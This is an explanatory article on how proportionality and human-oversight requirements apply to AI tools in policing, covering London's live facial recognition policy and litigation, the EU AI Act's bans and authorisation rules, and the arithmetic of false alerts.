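# Proportionality and human oversight for AI used in policing and other coercive state powers

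## What coercive powers, proportionality and human oversight mean

Police forces, courts, immigration authorities and welfare agencies use artificial intelligence to help decide whom to stop, search, arrest, detain, investigate or penalise. These powers are coercive because the state restricts a person's liberty, or imposes a burden, without that person's consent. Under European human rights law, using AI to help exercise such a power generally has to be proportionate, which roughly means that it does enough good to justify the harm to people's rights and that no less intrusive measure would work. Lawmakers, courts and police policies also call for human oversight, meaning that people who understand the system and have the authority to reject its output remain responsible for the outcome.

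### From an alert to a stop

On 23 February 2024 Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, was near London Bridge station when the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system matched him with a man on its watchlist, the set of images of people the police were looking for. As Holgate and Farbey (2026) explain in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, cameras capture faces in a public place, and software expresses each face as a set of numbers and compares it with those for people on the watchlist. If the comparison reaches a pre-set score, the similarity threshold, the system alerts officers, who look at the two images and decide what to do, if anything.

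The man on the watchlist was Thompson's brother, who was on bail on suspicion of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson. The officers doubted that they had the right person, but they still detained and questioned Thompson, made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints.

The tool's output was a false alert, since Thompson was not the man on the list. The officers decided to approach him and then to continue despite their doubts. The coercive act was the detention, with the questioning and the threat that came with it. People often treat these three things as one and say that "the AI" stopped someone, which hides where things went wrong. A more accurate system might have spared Thompson the encounter, but once the alert was issued, no improvement to the software would have changed how the officers responded to their doubts.

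The system affected people's rights before the stop, because it had already measured the face of everyone else who passed the camera, most of whom the police had no reason to look for. It deletes the biometric data immediately when there is no match, which reduces the intrusion but does not eliminate it.

### Four kinds of tool

Facial recognition is the AI tool that European security forces use most, according to *Law and Policy on the use of Artificial Intelligence by Police* (2024), a survey by the campaigning organisation Fair Trials. Live systems compare passing faces with a watchlist and issue alerts within moments. With retrospective systems, officers submit a stored image, such as a frame of CCTV, and the software searches a database of photographs for similar faces. Spain's interior ministry has experimented with a retrospective system called ABIS, which compares a face with photographs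 on file and shows how closely the features match as a percentage. This percentage measures resemblance, not the probability that both pictures show the same person, which also depends on how many faces are in the database and whether the right one is among them.

Other tools search linked police databases for connections between records that different bodies collected for different reasons, such as a phone number that appears in two investigations or five burglaries that look like the work of one group. French law allows the police to run databases of this type to find links between people, events and serial offences. Belgium's i-Police plan, as Fair Trials described it in 2024, was more ambitious. It would have put all police data in one cloud system, at a cost of about €300 million, searched the national register and judicial databases automatically, and compared the results with surveillance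 images, photographs and fingerprints. The intrusion comes from combining records that may each reveal little.

A risk score is a computed estimate of how likely a person is to offend, abscond, commit fraud or come to harm. The inputs typically include age, past arrests and convictions, and sometimes questionnaire answers or records from other agencies. The output is a number, or a band such as low, medium or high. Scores are harder to check than alerts. An officer can check a facial recognition alert by comparing two pictures, but nobody can check a score such as "high risk of reoffending within two years" when it is made, because it predicts a future event. If the authorities detain the person because of the score, they may never learn whether the prediction was correct.

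Software for detecting benefit fraud uses administrative records such as claims, declared income, tax and employment data, addresses, and who lives with whom. It looks for records that contradict each other or claims that resemble past frauds, and produces a flag, a ranking of cases to investigate or, in some systems, the amount of a supposed overpayment. An agency that stops a payment, demands money back or adds a penalty because of a flag is using coercive power, even if no police officer is involved, and often on people with little other income or savings.

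### The proportionality test in four steps

British courts take their usual statement of the test from a case that had nothing to do with AI, the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty’s Treasury (No 2)* (2013). In October 2009 the Treasury ordered everyone in the UK financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The bank challenged the order. Lord Sumption, in the lead judgment, set out four questions, which Sales and Rose (2025), in *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs*, restated in a later sanctions case:

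1. **Legitimate aim.** Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. **Suitability.** Is there a rational connection between the measure and the objective?
3. **Necessity.** Could the state have used a less intrusive measure without compromising the objective?
4. **Fair balance.** Given all this, and the severity of the consequences, does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the interests of the community?

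A measure has to pass all four. Lord Sumption added that the questions are logically separate but overlap in practice, because the same facts tend to matter to more than one.

Bank Mellat won by five votes to four. The majority held that the risk the Treasury feared came with international banking in general and that Bank Mellat posed no more of it than comparable banks did, so singling it out was arbitrary and disproportionate. The four dissenters applied the same test to the same facts and found the order proportionate. Much of the difference lay in how much latitude, or "margin of appreciation", each side gave the government, which is a recurring point of dispute. Sales and Rose allow ministers a wide margin on foreign policy and national security, where they have expertise and answer to voters, but see no reason to think a minister is better placed than a judge to assess how a measure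 affects the person subject to it. A police force defending an AI tool can likewise expect courts to give some weight to its knowledge of crime, but less to its view of how much a wrongful stop matters.

The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Case of S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008) illustrates the test. The court had to decide whether the police could keep the fingerprints and DNA of people who had not been convicted. S. was eleven when police arrested him for attempted robbery in January 2001, and a court acquitted him that June. Michael Marper was charged with harassing his partner. His case ended the same day S. was acquitted, after the couple had reconciled and prosecutors had dropped the charge. Both asked the police to destroy their samples, but the police refused, as the law in England and Wales allowed them to. The Strasbourg judges' reasoning fits the four-step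 list fairly well, although the list came five years later.

The court accepted that the state had a legitimate aim in keeping the data, which was to detect and prevent crime. On suitability, the government cited figures from the national database. By September 2005 it held 181,000 profiles that the police would have had to destroy under the older law. Of these, 8,251 had since matched traces from crime scenes, in connection with 13,079 offences that included 109 murders and 116 rapes. The applicants replied that a match is not a conviction, and the judges agreed that the figures did not show how many convictions had depended on keeping these samples. In most of the individual cases that the government described, the police had matched a suspect's DNA with an older crime-scene trace, which they could have done without keeping anyone's profile indefinitely. The court still accepted that the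 larger database had helped. Suitability is relatively easy to show, and evidence that is enough for it may not be enough for the later steps.

The comparison with other countries helped test whether keeping the DNA was necessary. Scotland kept unconvicted people's DNA only if they were adults charged with violent or sexual offences, and only for three years, with a possible two-year extension. Most other European states with DNA databases destroyed such material soon after an acquittal. England, Wales and Northern Ireland appeared to be alone in keeping it indefinitely for any suspect of any age, and the government's statistics did not establish that such broad retention was necessary.

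The government lost on fair balance, and all seventeen judges found a violation. They were struck by the "blanket and indiscriminate nature" of the power, which covered minor and serious offences, applied to children and adults, and had no time limit. People who had been acquitted had little chance of getting their data removed. The court also rejected the argument that storage harms nobody until a match occurs, holding that storage itself affects private life, however the data is later used. The case had earlier gone to Britain's highest court, which ruled for the government, and where Lord Steyn considered any interference very modest and the benefits enormous. According to the Council of Europe's *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, the case led to the destruction of innocent people's DNA records.

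In the judgment, the European Court of Human Rights held that a state claiming a pioneer role in developing new police technology "bears special responsibility for striking the right balance".

### Which rights the test can limit

S. and Marper relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Articles 10 and 11, which protect freedom of expression and peaceful assembly, have the same structure. Each article sets out a right, then allows the state to interfere with it if the interference has a basis in law and is "necessary in a democratic society" for one of a list of aims, such as public safety or the prevention of crime. The proportionality test applies mainly to these rights. Live facial recognition at a demonstration can engage all three, since people who expect the police to scan their faces may stay at home.

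The legal basis comes first, and it has to meet a standard called quality of law, which requires rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. Thompson and the campaigner Silkie Carlo challenged the Metropolitan Police's current policy on that standard only. Holgate and Farbey point out that the claimants raised no issue of proportionality. The claim failed in April 2026, but the ruling does not settle whether any particular deployment is proportionate.

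The right to liberty works differently because Article 5 permits detention only on listed grounds. According to *Relevant human rights and principles*, the Council of Europe's guide to AI and the Convention, an arrest needs reasonable suspicion based on verifiable and objective facts with a direct link to criminal activity. Detention must be necessary and proportionate in addition to meeting this requirement, so a government cannot make up for missing suspicion by pointing to the amount of crime that a tool prevents. The guide also warns that if nobody can explain how a predictive system reached its result, the result may be too opaque to count as a verifiable fact.

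The right to a fair hearing, in Article 6, allows limits on some of its parts, such as access to sensitive evidence, but a state may not sacrifice the overall fairness of the proceedings for efficiency. Article 14, which prohibits discrimination, allows a state to treat groups differently if it has an objective justification, and a court will test that justification partly by asking whether the difference is proportionate to its aim. A state using a tool that produces more false alerts for one ethnic group would need such a justification, and it would be a weak one to say that the software already had this flaw when the state acquired it.

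Canada uses a test closely related to the four-step test, set out by its Supreme Court in *R v Oakes* (1986). The United States has no general proportionality test, and its courts mostly address similar questions through other rules, including the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and seizures. An arrest requires probable cause, and a brief stop requires reasonable suspicion, a rule that dates from *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). If a court finds that no search or seizure took place, the Fourth Amendment inquiry ends there, even if the police scanned many people's faces. US law also has no real equivalent of the necessity step for police stops. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that a stop can be reasonable even where officers had a less intrusive way to investigate.

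The other route is due process, which concerns the procedure the government must follow before it takes away someone's liberty or property. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a dispute over disability benefits, courts weigh the importance of what the person stands to lose, the risk of error under the existing procedure together with the likely value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. This test suits automated fraud detection fairly well because the risk of error is one of the factors. It is less useful to someone who objects to the tool being used at all.

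### Three jobs for people

"Human oversight" can refer to three different jobs. The first is deciding individual cases, where a person reviews each output and chooses whether to act on it, as London officers do when they compare the two images behind an alert. The second is monitoring, where a person watches the system as it runs and can intervene, but doesn't have to approve every result. The third is supervising the system as a whole, which includes deciding whether to use it, where, against whom and on what evidence, and withdrawing it if it performs badly.

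The London policy has people in all these positions. The High Court's summary of *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) describes a trained operator who watches the live feed and a chain of command in which senior officers authorise deployments. Every deployment requires a proportionality assessment that covers the risk of discouraging lawful protest.

These people can catch different mistakes. The officer comparing two photographs may notice that the ears don't match, but cannot tell from one alert that the system produces false alerts twice as often for Black women as for white men. A supervisor with six months of records could find that disparity, but could not tell whether the man now standing outside the station is the right one. An organisation that puts a person at only one of these points may miss the errors that people at the other points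 could catch. Even a person who is well placed to catch an error may miss it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *AI in policing*, a report by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, asks for oversight that is "real, informed and supported".

### Why a reviewed decision can still be disproportionate

JUSTICE lists that requirement separately from proportionate safeguards, and the law gives good reason to do so. Sales and Rose explain that a court deciding on proportionality looks at the substance of what the state did, so it may find that a measure fails to strike a fair balance even if the decision-maker considered every relevant factor and reached a rational conclusion. They were writing about ministers, but the same point applies to an officer who reviews an alert. Suppose that the police scan everyone at a large march to find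 one person wanted for an unpaid fine. However carefully an officer checked each alert, and even if no one was wrongly stopped, the scanning would be very hard to justify, because the aim is so minor compared with the effect on thousands of marchers.

Conversely, a search for a murder suspect, with a watchlist of one and cameras at a single station for an afternoon, might pass all four steps on paper. But if the officers then treat every alert as an identification, they will handcuff innocent people. Bank Mellat's case involved another requirement. The bank also won, by six votes to three, on the ground that the Treasury gave it no chance to respond before the order took effect. Lawyers working on automated decisions place this requirement under contestability, the practical ability to learn of a decision, challenge it and get it reversed.

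Human oversight is one of several considerations in the proportionality test. The European Court of Human Rights faulted the British DNA rules partly because they provided no independent review of whether keeping a particular person's data was justified. Such a review would have counted in the government's favour, but it would probably not have been enough to justify a scheme that kept an acquitted eleven-year-old's DNA for life.

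## Checking that the law permits the use

Before a police force weighs an AI tool's benefits against its effects on people's rights, it has to establish that the law allows the use. Part of this is reading statutes, since legislators have banned some uses outright and made others depend on a court's permission. The harder part is the quality-of-law requirement, under which a use that no statute forbids can still be unlawful if the rules governing it let officers do more or less what they like.

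Most of the relevant bans are in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), which does not apply in the United Kingdom. They took effect on 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025. About a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a review by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

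### Predicting who will commit a crime

Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that estimate how likely someone is to commit a crime based "solely" on profiling that person or judging their personality. Profiling, a term from data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance their behaviour, finances or movements. The ban would stop a police force from feeding residents' ages, addresses, debts and family circumstances into a model and then watching whoever it flagged as a likely burglar. It also stops companies from selling a system for that purpose.

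The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. Police can still use AI to support a person's assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, as long as that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. If a witness has placed a man's van outside a burgled house, detectives can use software to see how his movements fit with other burglaries. The ban also doesn't cover forecasts about places, because it concerns individuals, and the Future of Privacy Forum stresses that it does not prohibit all crime forecasting. Police can therefore map the streets where burglaries are most likely next week, although officers who act on the map will still be stopping individuals. Nor does the ban cover scoring how likely a benefit claim is to contain an honest mistake, since a mistake is not an offence.

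The European Commission's guidelines on the bans do not bind the courts. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 25*, a law firm's summary, the guidelines say a ban applies only if all its conditions are met. A risk score built from police records may count as predicting crime, but it is banned only if it also rests solely on profiling or personality. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), notes that the guidelines generally do not apply the ban to systems that profile organisations. They do apply it to some private bodies, such as a contractor working for the police or a bank that predicts customers' offending to comply with money-laundering rules.

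The difficult cases will probably be scores that mix profiling with a few facts. A developer could add an old arrest to a model that otherwise runs on demographic data and argue that the score no longer rests "solely" on profiling. This argument is largely untested but looks weak, because the exemption requires facts directly linked to a criminal activity, and an old arrest may have nothing to do with any crime now under investigation.

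### Live facial recognition in the EU

The AI Act's term for live facial recognition is "real-time remote biometric identification", a category that also includes recognising people from a distance by other features, such as the way they walk. Article 5(1)(h) bans its use for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- a targeted search for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
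- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying someone suspected of one of the serious offences in the Act's Annex II, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

The exceptions apply only in member states that have passed a law allowing these uses and setting detailed rules for them. Each state can allow some of the purposes or none of them. In a country with no such law, the police cannot use live facial recognition even to look for a kidnapped child.

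Suppose a country has passed the law, and its police believe a man who has abducted a girl will take her through the central station tonight. The force must have assessed the system's impact on fundamental rights and registered it in an EU database, though in an urgent case it can register afterwards. It then applies, with reasons, to a judge or to an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. Each use needs its own "express and specific authorisation", according to the European Commission's *Recital 35* page, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble. The force therefore cannot rely on a general permit for the year.

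The judge can approve the request only on objective evidence or clear indications that the use is necessary and proportionate. The approval must cover no more time, area or people than is strictly necessary. For the abducted girl, that might mean one station on one evening, with two people on the watchlist. The police can use the system only to confirm the identity of the people they are specifically targeting.

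If there is no time to apply first, the police can switch the cameras on and ask for authorisation within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. They must also notify the national data protection authority and the authority that supervises AI products. A close match alone would not justify an arrest, because the Act forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person that is based solely on the system's output.

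### Searching stored images

Article 26(10) sets looser rules for retrospective facial recognition, permitting it with conditions rather than banning it with exceptions. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, police who use such a system for a targeted search for a suspect or a convicted person must request authorisation either beforehand or "without undue delay and no later than 48 hours". They can search before requesting authorisation without having to show that the case was urgent. The request can go to a court or to an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. Unlike Article 5, Article 26(10) does not require that authority to be independent. If the request is refused, the police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

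There is a large exception: the police need no authorisation to initially identify a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. If a shop's CCTV shows a man stabbing a security guard, detectives can apparently run his face against their custody photographs without authorisation. Once they have his name, they need authorisation to search a month of footage from railway stations to find out where he went. Putting a name to an unknown face is probably the most familiar use of this technology, so the authorisation rule may not affect much of what police do with it.

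Other conditions apply even to that first search. The police must limit each use to what is strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence and record it in the case file. They cannot search in an untargeted way, without any link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a threat of an offence or a particular missing person. As with live systems, they cannot make a decision that has an adverse legal effect based only on the output. *Recital 95*, a part of the preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the footage should be a closed set that the police acquired legally. A force should also check where its reference photographs came from, because Article 5 bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or CCTV.

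Article 26(10) does not apply yet. The EU postponed the duties for this class of system, including systems used in law enforcement, in an amendment covered in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Until then, any requirement to get authorisation for retrospective searches has to come from other law.

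### When rules are clear enough to count as law

England and Wales have no statute on live facial recognition. The police rely on their common-law duty to prevent and detect crime, which the courts have interpreted as letting them photograph people in public and make reasonable use of the photographs. They need specific powers for physically intrusive methods, such as taking a DNA swab or entering a home, but the High Court decided in 2019 that facial recognition is not physically intrusive. Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the claimants in the 2026 case against the Metropolitan Police, accepted that the police had the power to use facial recognition but argued that the rules for using it were not good enough.

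Holgate and Farbey, the judges in their case, said that for the law to be good enough, its rules must be accessible and foreseeable. Accessible means that people can find and understand the rules. Foreseeable means that people have an adequate idea of the circumstances in which the state may interfere with their rights, though nobody is entitled to know exactly when it will. In an earlier Supreme Court case, *In re Gallagher* (2019), Lord Sumption said that the scope of a discretionary power must not in practice be "dependent on the will of those who apply it".

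Two stop and search cases show the difference between adequate and inadequate law. In *Gillan v United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights considered a power under the Terrorism Act 2000 that let officers search people without suspicion. The guidance told officers how to carry out a search but gave them no criteria for choosing whom to search, so they could act on a hunch. The court found the law inadequate. In *Roberts* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld a power to search for knives and other weapons. Police could authorise these searches only if they reasonably believed, based on evidence, that the searches were necessary, and only for a defined area and a limited time. Officers also had to tell the person why they were searching.

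A power can be broad and still pass this test. A rule that the police must scan every passenger at every railway station would probably pass, because it leaves officers no discretion to abuse. The objection to such a rule would be that it is disproportionate, which Lord Sumption treated as a separate issue. Courts expect more precise rules for more intrusive powers, so how precise the rules for live facial recognition must be depends on how intrusive the courts think it is.

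### Why the South Wales policy failed

Ed Bridges brought the first major British challenge to live facial recognition, against South Wales Police. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won on this point in the Court of Appeal in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The court rejected his separate argument on proportionality. The judges placed the technology between keeping photographs and intelligence notes and keeping fingerprints and DNA. It was new and automated, used sensitive data, and processed the faces of large numbers of people who were of no interest to the police. But it involved nothing like bugging a home or taking a bodily sample.

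The court then looked in the force's documents for rules on who could go on a watchlist and where the cameras could go. Some of the watchlist categories were clear enough, such as people suspected of an offence or wanted on a warrant. But one category was "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone an officer wanted information about. None of the documents contained criteria for location. An officer could therefore choose both the person and the place, with no rule for judging whether the choice was wrong.

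The force also relied on the Data Protection Act 2018. The court accepted that the Act was an important part of the legal framework. Holgate and Farbey explain that it did not fill the gap because, together with the force's policies, it required only that a deployment be necessary for a proper law enforcement purpose. Looking for wanted people is a proper purpose on any street, so this requirement gives an officer little guidance on which street to choose or whose face to look for. The national code of practice on surveillance cameras did not supply the missing criteria either.

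Bridges's lawyers had argued that the police should have to suspect that the people they sought would be in the area, put only serious criminals on the list, and confine the cameras to places such as airports and large events. The Court of Appeal required none of this. The court considered it "crucial" that the system already automatically and almost instantaneously deleted data on anyone who did not match, and otherwise left the police to write better rules.

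### The London policy's rules on why, who and where

Thompson and Carlo sued in May 2024 over an earlier Metropolitan Police policy. The force asked for the case to be paused while it reviewed its rules, and published a new policy on 11 September 2024, which the claimants then challenged instead. *Facial recognition fight*, by Big Brother Watch, the campaign group Carlo directs, credits the legal action with the change, but Holgate and Farbey record that the force had decided on a review in March, ten weeks before the claim. The force admitted that parts of the old policy were not clearly expressed. It also removed broad watchlist categories for victims, associates of wanted people and people at risk of harm. Victims of serious crime and vulnerable people can still be on a list, but only when specific intelligence places them near the cameras.

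Under the new policy, every deployment must fall within one of three permitted uses, follow the rules on watchlists, images and locations, and meet requirements to tell the public. An authorising officer must also have found it proportionate after a three-stage assessment. The rules on who can be on a watchlist and where cameras can be used depend on the purpose of the deployment.

| Why: the permitted use | Where the cameras can go | Who can be on the watchlist |
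|---|---|---|
| Policing a hotspot for crime or missing people | The hotspot, or access routes within about 300 metres of it | For crime: suspects in the offence types that affect the hotspot; suspects in serious crime; people the courts want; people under certain court orders; offenders under public protection arrangements. For missing people: everyone the force is trying to find |
| Protecting critical national infrastructure, or a public event where intelligence points to a likely threat to safety | The site and up to about 300 metres around it, or close to the nearest transport access points | A longer list that includes people with terrorism convictions, suspects in offences that threaten public safety, and people under banning orders |
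| Acting on specific intelligence | The place where a person eligible for the watchlist is likely to be | Suspects in serious crime; people the courts want; offenders under public protection arrangements; missing and vulnerable people; in some cases, victims of serious crime |

The force used the infrastructure and event rules at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025 and at Heathrow Airport that November. The court case was mostly about crime hotspots.

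A crime hotspot is an area about 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the speed at which it is rising, is in the upper quartile for the local command unit. Because the threshold is relative, even the command unit with the least crime has hotspots. Officers can judge whether an area qualifies from crime data, intelligence reports or "operational experience". In practice, the force divides London into a fixed grid of hexagons, each 400 metres from corner to corner. It scores each hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days they happened on, then adjusts for the scores of neighbouring hexagons.

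The range of offences is also fairly wide. An officer has to identify the main kinds of crime in the hotspot, and the policy's list runs from terrorism and modern slavery to theft and damage to property. So if a shopping street is a hotspot because of theft, a suspected shoplifter can be on the watchlist there.

### How much of London the policy covers

The claimants wanted to show that these rules hardly limited the police, so they asked Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London who normally works on health care, to model the hotspot definition. Using public crime data and a grid of squares, he estimated that 47% of the Metropolitan Police's area could count as hotspots and another 38% as access routes, or 85% in total.

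Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on facial recognition for the force, replied that Utley had included back gardens, business premises and the Thames. He had also treated everything within 300 metres of a hotspot as an access route. In the force's own model, hotspots covered 25% of London, and the parts of them where police could place cameras covered 7.6%. Utley then repeated his analysis using only roads, tracks and paths, and got 52% for hotspots and 10% for access routes, a total of 62%.

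The figures of 7.6% and 62% appear to measure different things. The police's 7.6% is a share of all the land in London, including gardens and the river, and leaves out the access routes. Utley's 62% seems to be a share of the roads and paths. The force probably has the better estimate of how many hotspots there are, because it used its own grid and data. But a Londoner would learn little from the 7.6% about how many of the streets she walks along could have cameras.

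The judges, Holgate and Farbey, refused to admit Utley's reports, mainly because they thought the percentage of London covered by the policy did not matter. The size of the area a policy covers does not determine whether its rules are clear or leave decisions to an officer's whim. Choosing the top quarter of areas for crime rather than the top tenth allows cameras in more of London, but the claimants had not challenged that choice, and the judges saw nothing arbitrary in it.

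They also found that the reports did not support the claimants' main point, that the police could pick almost any busy place. Utley's instructions did not mention footfall. Chiswick's evidence did, and it showed that cameras captured about 97 faces a minute at one hotspot, a shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush, and about 9 a minute at another, in Thornton Heath. Some of the busiest places in the city, including Tower Bridge and Tate Modern, would not meet the hotspot criteria.

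### Why the court upheld the London policy

The claimants objected that "operational experience" was too subjective to be a criterion. The judges disagreed, because they read it as the force's collective knowledge of policing London and because the policy ties it to the specific question of whether the area is in the upper quartile for crime. They thought this was very different from the individual officer's hunch in *Gillan*.

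A stronger objection was that people on the list don't need any connection to the place. Someone who lives and offends in south-west London could be on a watchlist in the north-east. The judges replied that two of the five categories for crime hotspots do have a link, because the person's suspected offence, or the court order against them, has to relate to the kinds of crime that affect the hotspot. The person still doesn't need a connection to the place itself. The force conceded that the other three categories had no link, and for those the judges relied on the policy's other limits, especially the proportionality assessment.

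They added that once the police are entitled to scan a crowd for some people, adding more names to the list does not affect the rights of innocent passers-by. This seems inconsistent with evidence in the same judgment. In tests by the National Physical Laboratory in 2023, the software wrongly matched about one person in 60,000 against a watchlist of 1,000, and about one in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000. The force has since raised its similarity threshold, which lowers the risk, but the longer list is still likely to produce more false alerts. The additional false alerts do not make the policy unclear, so considering them may not have changed the result, but they would matter more in a case about proportionality.

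The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public watchdog that intervened in the case, asked the judges to treat the technology as more intrusive than the court in *Bridges* had, which would have required more precise rules. The judges saw no significant change in the technology since *Bridges*. They held that the policy's rules on why, who and where worked together, and that the proportionality assessment was a real constraint, with practical guidance on schools, clinics and protests. They rejected the claimants' argument that the assessment merely restated the law and told officers to follow it.

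The case did not test how well that constraint works in practice. Records for 2023 and 2024 contained watchlists of identical size for different locations, and the judges accepted that the force may have used the same list twice. If so, that raises doubts about how carefully officers had fitted each list to its location. But the judges treated this as a question about how the police apply the policy, and the claim was only about whether the policy was clear enough. William Page of Birmingham Law School, writing for the media law blog Inforrm, criticises the claimants for framing the case so narrowly. They did not challenge proportionality, so the ruling does not decide whether scanning so many people is justified. Their argument about discrimination was too thin for the judges to act on, although the judges accepted that a discriminatory policy would fail the quality-of-law test.

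The judges also declined to consider permanent cameras, because they regarded doing so as speculation about the future. The force had already run a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, and by June 2026 it planned to install them in the West End and Soho by the end of the year, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Page argues that the force should amend the policy, which it wrote mainly for mobile deployments.

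Thompson has said he intends to appeal, and Big Brother Watch has been raising money for the appeal. There seems to be no public report yet of a court granting or refusing permission, so the ruling stands for now.

### Published policy or detailed statute

British courts have accepted for some years that the rules limiting a police power need not be in a statute, as long as they operate within a legal framework and somebody can enforce them. Putting the rules in a policy has practical advantages. The Metropolitan Police raised its similarity threshold twice in July 2024 and rewrote its whole policy that September, faster than Parliament would normally change a statute. Holgate and Farbey also doubted that any document could list in advance every consideration that might lead the police to choose one location over another.

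Critics reply that this lets the police set the limits on their own power. The force chose the upper quartile itself, and nobody outside the force has to approve a deployment. Big Brother Watch wants the law to restrict live facial recognition to the most serious cases. The government has promised to put a legal framework before Parliament.

The AI Act suggests how much difference a detailed statute could make. Between September 2024 and May 2025 the Metropolitan Police carried out 130 deployments, each with a watchlist of at least 13,419 names. Article 5 would have required the police to get an outside authority's permission each time and to show that they were targeting specific individuals for a permitted purpose. Ordinary theft is not among the offences in Annex II. The usual London deployment probably could not qualify.

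But a statute does not guarantee clear rules. The search power that failed the clarity test in *Gillan* came from an Act of Parliament, and the London rules that passed it were a police document. Critics mostly object to the number of people scanned, the inclusion of minor offences and the lack of outside approval, and a clarity test can do little about those. They would need to win a case on proportionality or persuade Parliament to legislate. Meanwhile, the April ruling does not prevent the force from widening its definition of a hotspot, provided it publishes the change and makes it clear.

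## Showing that the tool serves its purpose

To pass the suitability step of the proportionality test, a police force has to show that a tool helps achieve the force's stated aim. It needs evidence that the tool's outputs are correct, for example that the people a facial recognition system flags are on the watchlist. It also needs evidence that correct outputs help achieve the aim, because even an accurate system won't find wanted people if none of them pass its cameras.

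Under the London policy, the main aim of live facial recognition is to find people on the watchlist, though it may also help to deter or disrupt crime. Holgate and Farbey explain that the officer who authorises a deployment must be satisfied that it is likely to achieve one of the policy's objectives. Arrests can be evidence that the police are finding people on the watchlist, but the force needs evidence about crime to show that the cameras deter anyone.

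### When most alerts are wrong

The true positive rate is the share of sought people passing the camera whom the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of other passers-by whom it flags. An officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong, which depends on both rates and on how many of the passers-by are sought.

Suppose 50,000 people walk past a camera and five of them are on the watchlist. The system recognises 80% of people on the list and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It will issue four correct alerts and about 50 false ones, so 93% of its alerts will be wrong, even though it classified 99.9% of people correctly. If 500 of the 50,000 were on the list, the same system would issue 400 correct alerts and about 50 false ones, so only 11% would be wrong. If *p* is the share of passers-by who are on the list, *T* the true positive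 rate and *F* the false positive rate, the share of alerts that are wrong is *F*(1 − *p*) / (*F*(1 − *p*) + *Tp*).

A British Transport Police pilot at London railway stations was an extreme case of this. The police scanned over 330,000 faces and got one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The false positive rate was tiny, but the police found nobody with the cameras. The Metropolitan Police used to have a similar problem, but false alerts fell from 87.5% of its alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to the local news site South West Londoner.

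Police forces usually publish the more flattering of two false alert rates. On 9 April 2026, live facial recognition cameras in Harlesden, north-west London, produced nine alerts, one of them false. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of each deployment, lists that day's false alert rate as 0.016%, because the force divides false alerts by the 5,998 faces scanned. Dividing by the nine alerts instead gives a rate of 11%.

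### Why London has fewer false alerts than the laboratory predicted

The main accuracy test of the London system is Mansfield's (2023) *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, conducted for the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. In summer 2022, 405 volunteers, most hired through agencies for film extras, walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about 4,000 times in total. The laboratory later compared the footage with photographs of the volunteers and about 178,000 custody images of other people. It counted false alerts only for the volunteers because it could not identify the other passers-by.

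At a similarity threshold of 0.6, twelve of the walks produced a false alert, a rate of 0.3%. Mansfield scaled this down to 0.017%, or about one in 6,000, for a watchlist of 10,000, which is 17.8 times shorter than the one tested. All twelve false alerts involved just seven people, so the estimate is based on very few faces.

Between 11 September 2024 and 10 May 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned 1,707,194 faces in 130 deployments. At a false alert rate of 0.017% for a watchlist of 10,000 names, this should have produced about 290 false alerts. The watchlists averaged 15,537 names, so Mansfield's scaling raises the prediction to about 450. But the police recorded no false alerts among 453 alerts from 11 September to 31 December 2024, and 12 false alerts from 1 January to 10 October 2025. The second period runs five months past the end of the scanning count, so at most 12 recorded false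 alerts came from those 1.7 million scans.

Most of the gap probably comes from the threshold, which the force had raised to 0.64 by then. Mansfield found no false alerts at 0.64, but 4,000 walks are too few to show that the rate is close to zero. He estimated only that it was below 0.004% for a watchlist of 10,000. That would still allow about 70 false alerts in 1.7 million faces, or just over 100 with the longer watchlists.

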